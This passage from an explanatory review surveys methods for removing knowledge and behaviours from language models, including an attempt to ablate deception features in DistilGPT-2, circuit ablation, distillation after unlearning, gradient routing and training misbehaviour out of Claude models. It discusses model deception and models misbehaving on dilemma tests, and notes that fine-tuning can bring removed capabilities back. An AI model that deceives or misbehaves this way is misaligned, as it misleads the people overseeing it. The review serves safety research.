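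Guo and colleagues tested this by editing three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to change the sport they gave for 16 or 64 athletes. They then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. About 20% of the original answers came back when the edits were in the lookup blocks, compared with up to 63% when the researchers had chosen the location by causal tracing. Only the lookup edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions. After edits at the locations chosen by causal tracing, probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers.

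This partly supports Hase and colleagues, because edits chosen by causal tracing often did no better than edits to the whole model. It's also the best evidence here that understanding a mechanism can help to remove something. But the relearning result comes from a single task with only three sports, because relearning in the other tasks was too easy or too hard to separate the methods. Finding the lookup blocks also took manual analysis of a kind of recall that researchers had already studied closely, and nobody has a comparable account of how a model deceives.

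### Removing deception ten times

In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) tried to remove deception from DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, by repeatedly removing some of its internal features. Deception here meant producing a false statement when the prompt called for one. In each cycle, Kapelko used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active on 1,000 false statements than on 1,000 true ones, removed up to 50 of those features, and then fine-tuned the model for several passes through the false statements alone.

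The deception score dropped after every removal and recovered during the fine-tuning, often to above its earlier level. Over ten cycles, the model also got worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between at each step) rose from 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko takes this as evidence that deception is distributed through the model and entangled with its general language ability.

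The experiment doesn't really test that. Fine-tuning on false statements teaches a model to produce them, so we would expect the behavior to return even if the ablation had completely erased the original mechanism. Kapelko's score measures how strongly features respond to false statements, not how often the model makes them. He also acknowledges that he didn't compare his ablation with removing random features. Perplexity rose mainly during fine-tuning, and repeated training on the same 1,000 sentences could have caused that without any ablation.

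At first Kapelko kept blocking the features from the first cycle, and perplexity jumped to 120. Fine-tuning had changed the model's internal representations so much that the old list of features no longer picked out the right ones. An engineer who updates a model may therefore have to search it again, even if the first search was perfect.

### What else a cut removes

Even a complete list of routes may be unusable if other abilities depend on the same parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured this damage in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They found circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. For each task, they compared the accuracy lost by ablating its own circuit with the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits. They did all this with two search methods:

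| Parts in the circuit | Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit | Share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 or 5.4 points | 88.6% or 78.4% |
| Single MLP neurons | 29.4 or 26.8 points | 3.9% or 4.5% |

When circuits were made up of attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating an unrelated task's circuit hurt performance on a task nearly as much as ablating that task's own circuit, because the circuits share most of their components. In one Llama model, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks under one search method, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Addition was a partial exception. When only the components that its circuit didn't share with another task's were removed, addition lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%.

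Neuron circuits were much more specific, but the neurons differed between examples. Ablating only the few that recur may miss the ones the model uses on a new prompt. Ablating the IOI neurons, for instance, did not change accuracy on IOI. The models may have had another route, or the search may have picked the wrong neurons.

The search method also had a surprisingly large effect on which circuits were found. The two methods' circuits of heads and blocks for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between one method's circuits for different tasks. Removing whole MLP blocks is also a coarse intervention, and Li and Subramani note that their results apply less directly to methods that adjust a single direction in the activations.

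### Removing a capability without finding it

*Distillation* trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that it can turn suppression into something close to removal.

One experiment used two small models, one that had learned English and Korean and one that had learned only English. The bilingual model was then trained until its outputs, including those on Korean text, were almost identical to the English-only model's, so it appeared to have forgotten Korean. Yet it relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

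A student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it doesn't acquire knowledge that the teacher never reveals in them, however many routes the teacher has to that knowledge. Lee and colleagues got similar results when they used ordinary unlearning on the teacher before distilling it, though the student was less robust when the unlearning was less thorough.

Training a new student is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They set the student's starting weights to

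$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N,$$

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the scale of the noise and α controls how much of the old model they overwrite. A larger α made the removal more durable but the repair more costly. At its strongest, the method matched retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute. It was less impressive on a 2-billion-parameter model and questions about dangerous knowledge. General knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues think that they distilled on too little data, only 0.015% as much as the model's original training had used.

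Filtering the training data avoids the problem by preventing any route from forming, but it depends on accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it would discard more than 8% of the training data.

*Gradient routing* keeps the unwanted material in the training data but controls which parts of the model learn it. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one attention head and 64 MLP units in each layer for biology. Articles labeled as biology could change only the reserved parts. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched off the reserved parts so that the model learned to work without them. They trained the whole model as usual on the rest. After training, they set the reserved parts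 to zero.

They then retrained several models on a mixture that included biology, and counted the steps until each was as good at biology as a model that had trained on everything:

| How the model lost biology | Steps to regain it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 |
| Gradient routing | 350 |

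None of these methods stops a model from learning biology from scratch, so the filtered models are a reasonable standard for successful removal. Gradient routing met that standard, although some of its resistance to relearning may come from the model being slightly worse overall. Gradient routing needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance.

Unlabeled biology text could still create a route outside the reserved parts. Shilov and colleagues measured this kind of leak by training a model on English and Spanish and leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they removed the reserved parts, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. Once the reserved parts begin to specialize in Spanish, unlabeled Spanish text mostly changes those parts too.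 Less Spanish leaked outside the reserved parts in larger models, but the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

*Gradient Routing* (2024), the earlier study of the method, used a model with 700 million parameters and only 20 labeled words related to virology. Removal raised the model's loss by 0.182 on text related to bioweapons and by 0.032 on general text, even after retraining on virology text. The model is small by current standards, and loss doesn't directly show whether a model could help someone do harm. A user could also supply the missing information in a prompt.

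The methods differ in what someone has to know beforehand:

| Method | Does someone have to locate the mechanism? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating circuits | Yes, every route | A check on other abilities |
| Editing the lookup stage | Yes, the stage where facts enter | The facts to change |
| Ordinary unlearning | No | Examples of the unwanted content |
| Unlearning, then distilling | No | The same examples and much more compute |
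| Filtering | No | Labels for the training data and a new training run |
| Gradient routing | No, the developer chooses the location | Some labels and a new training run |

### When the behavior is hard to label

Most of these methods assume that someone can identify the unwanted material. That's much easier for biology than for deception, which appears in novels, history books and advice on avoiding fraud. A model that had never read about deception would also be bad at recognizing it. For such behaviors, developers may have to train a model toward better conduct instead, then check whether the improvement extends beyond the training examples.

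In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared ways to train misbehavior out of older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test, but not its results in separate audits. The training may have closed only the route that the test exercised, or the model may have learned what to do in situations that looked like the test. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on the test to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did documents explaining how Claude should act and why.
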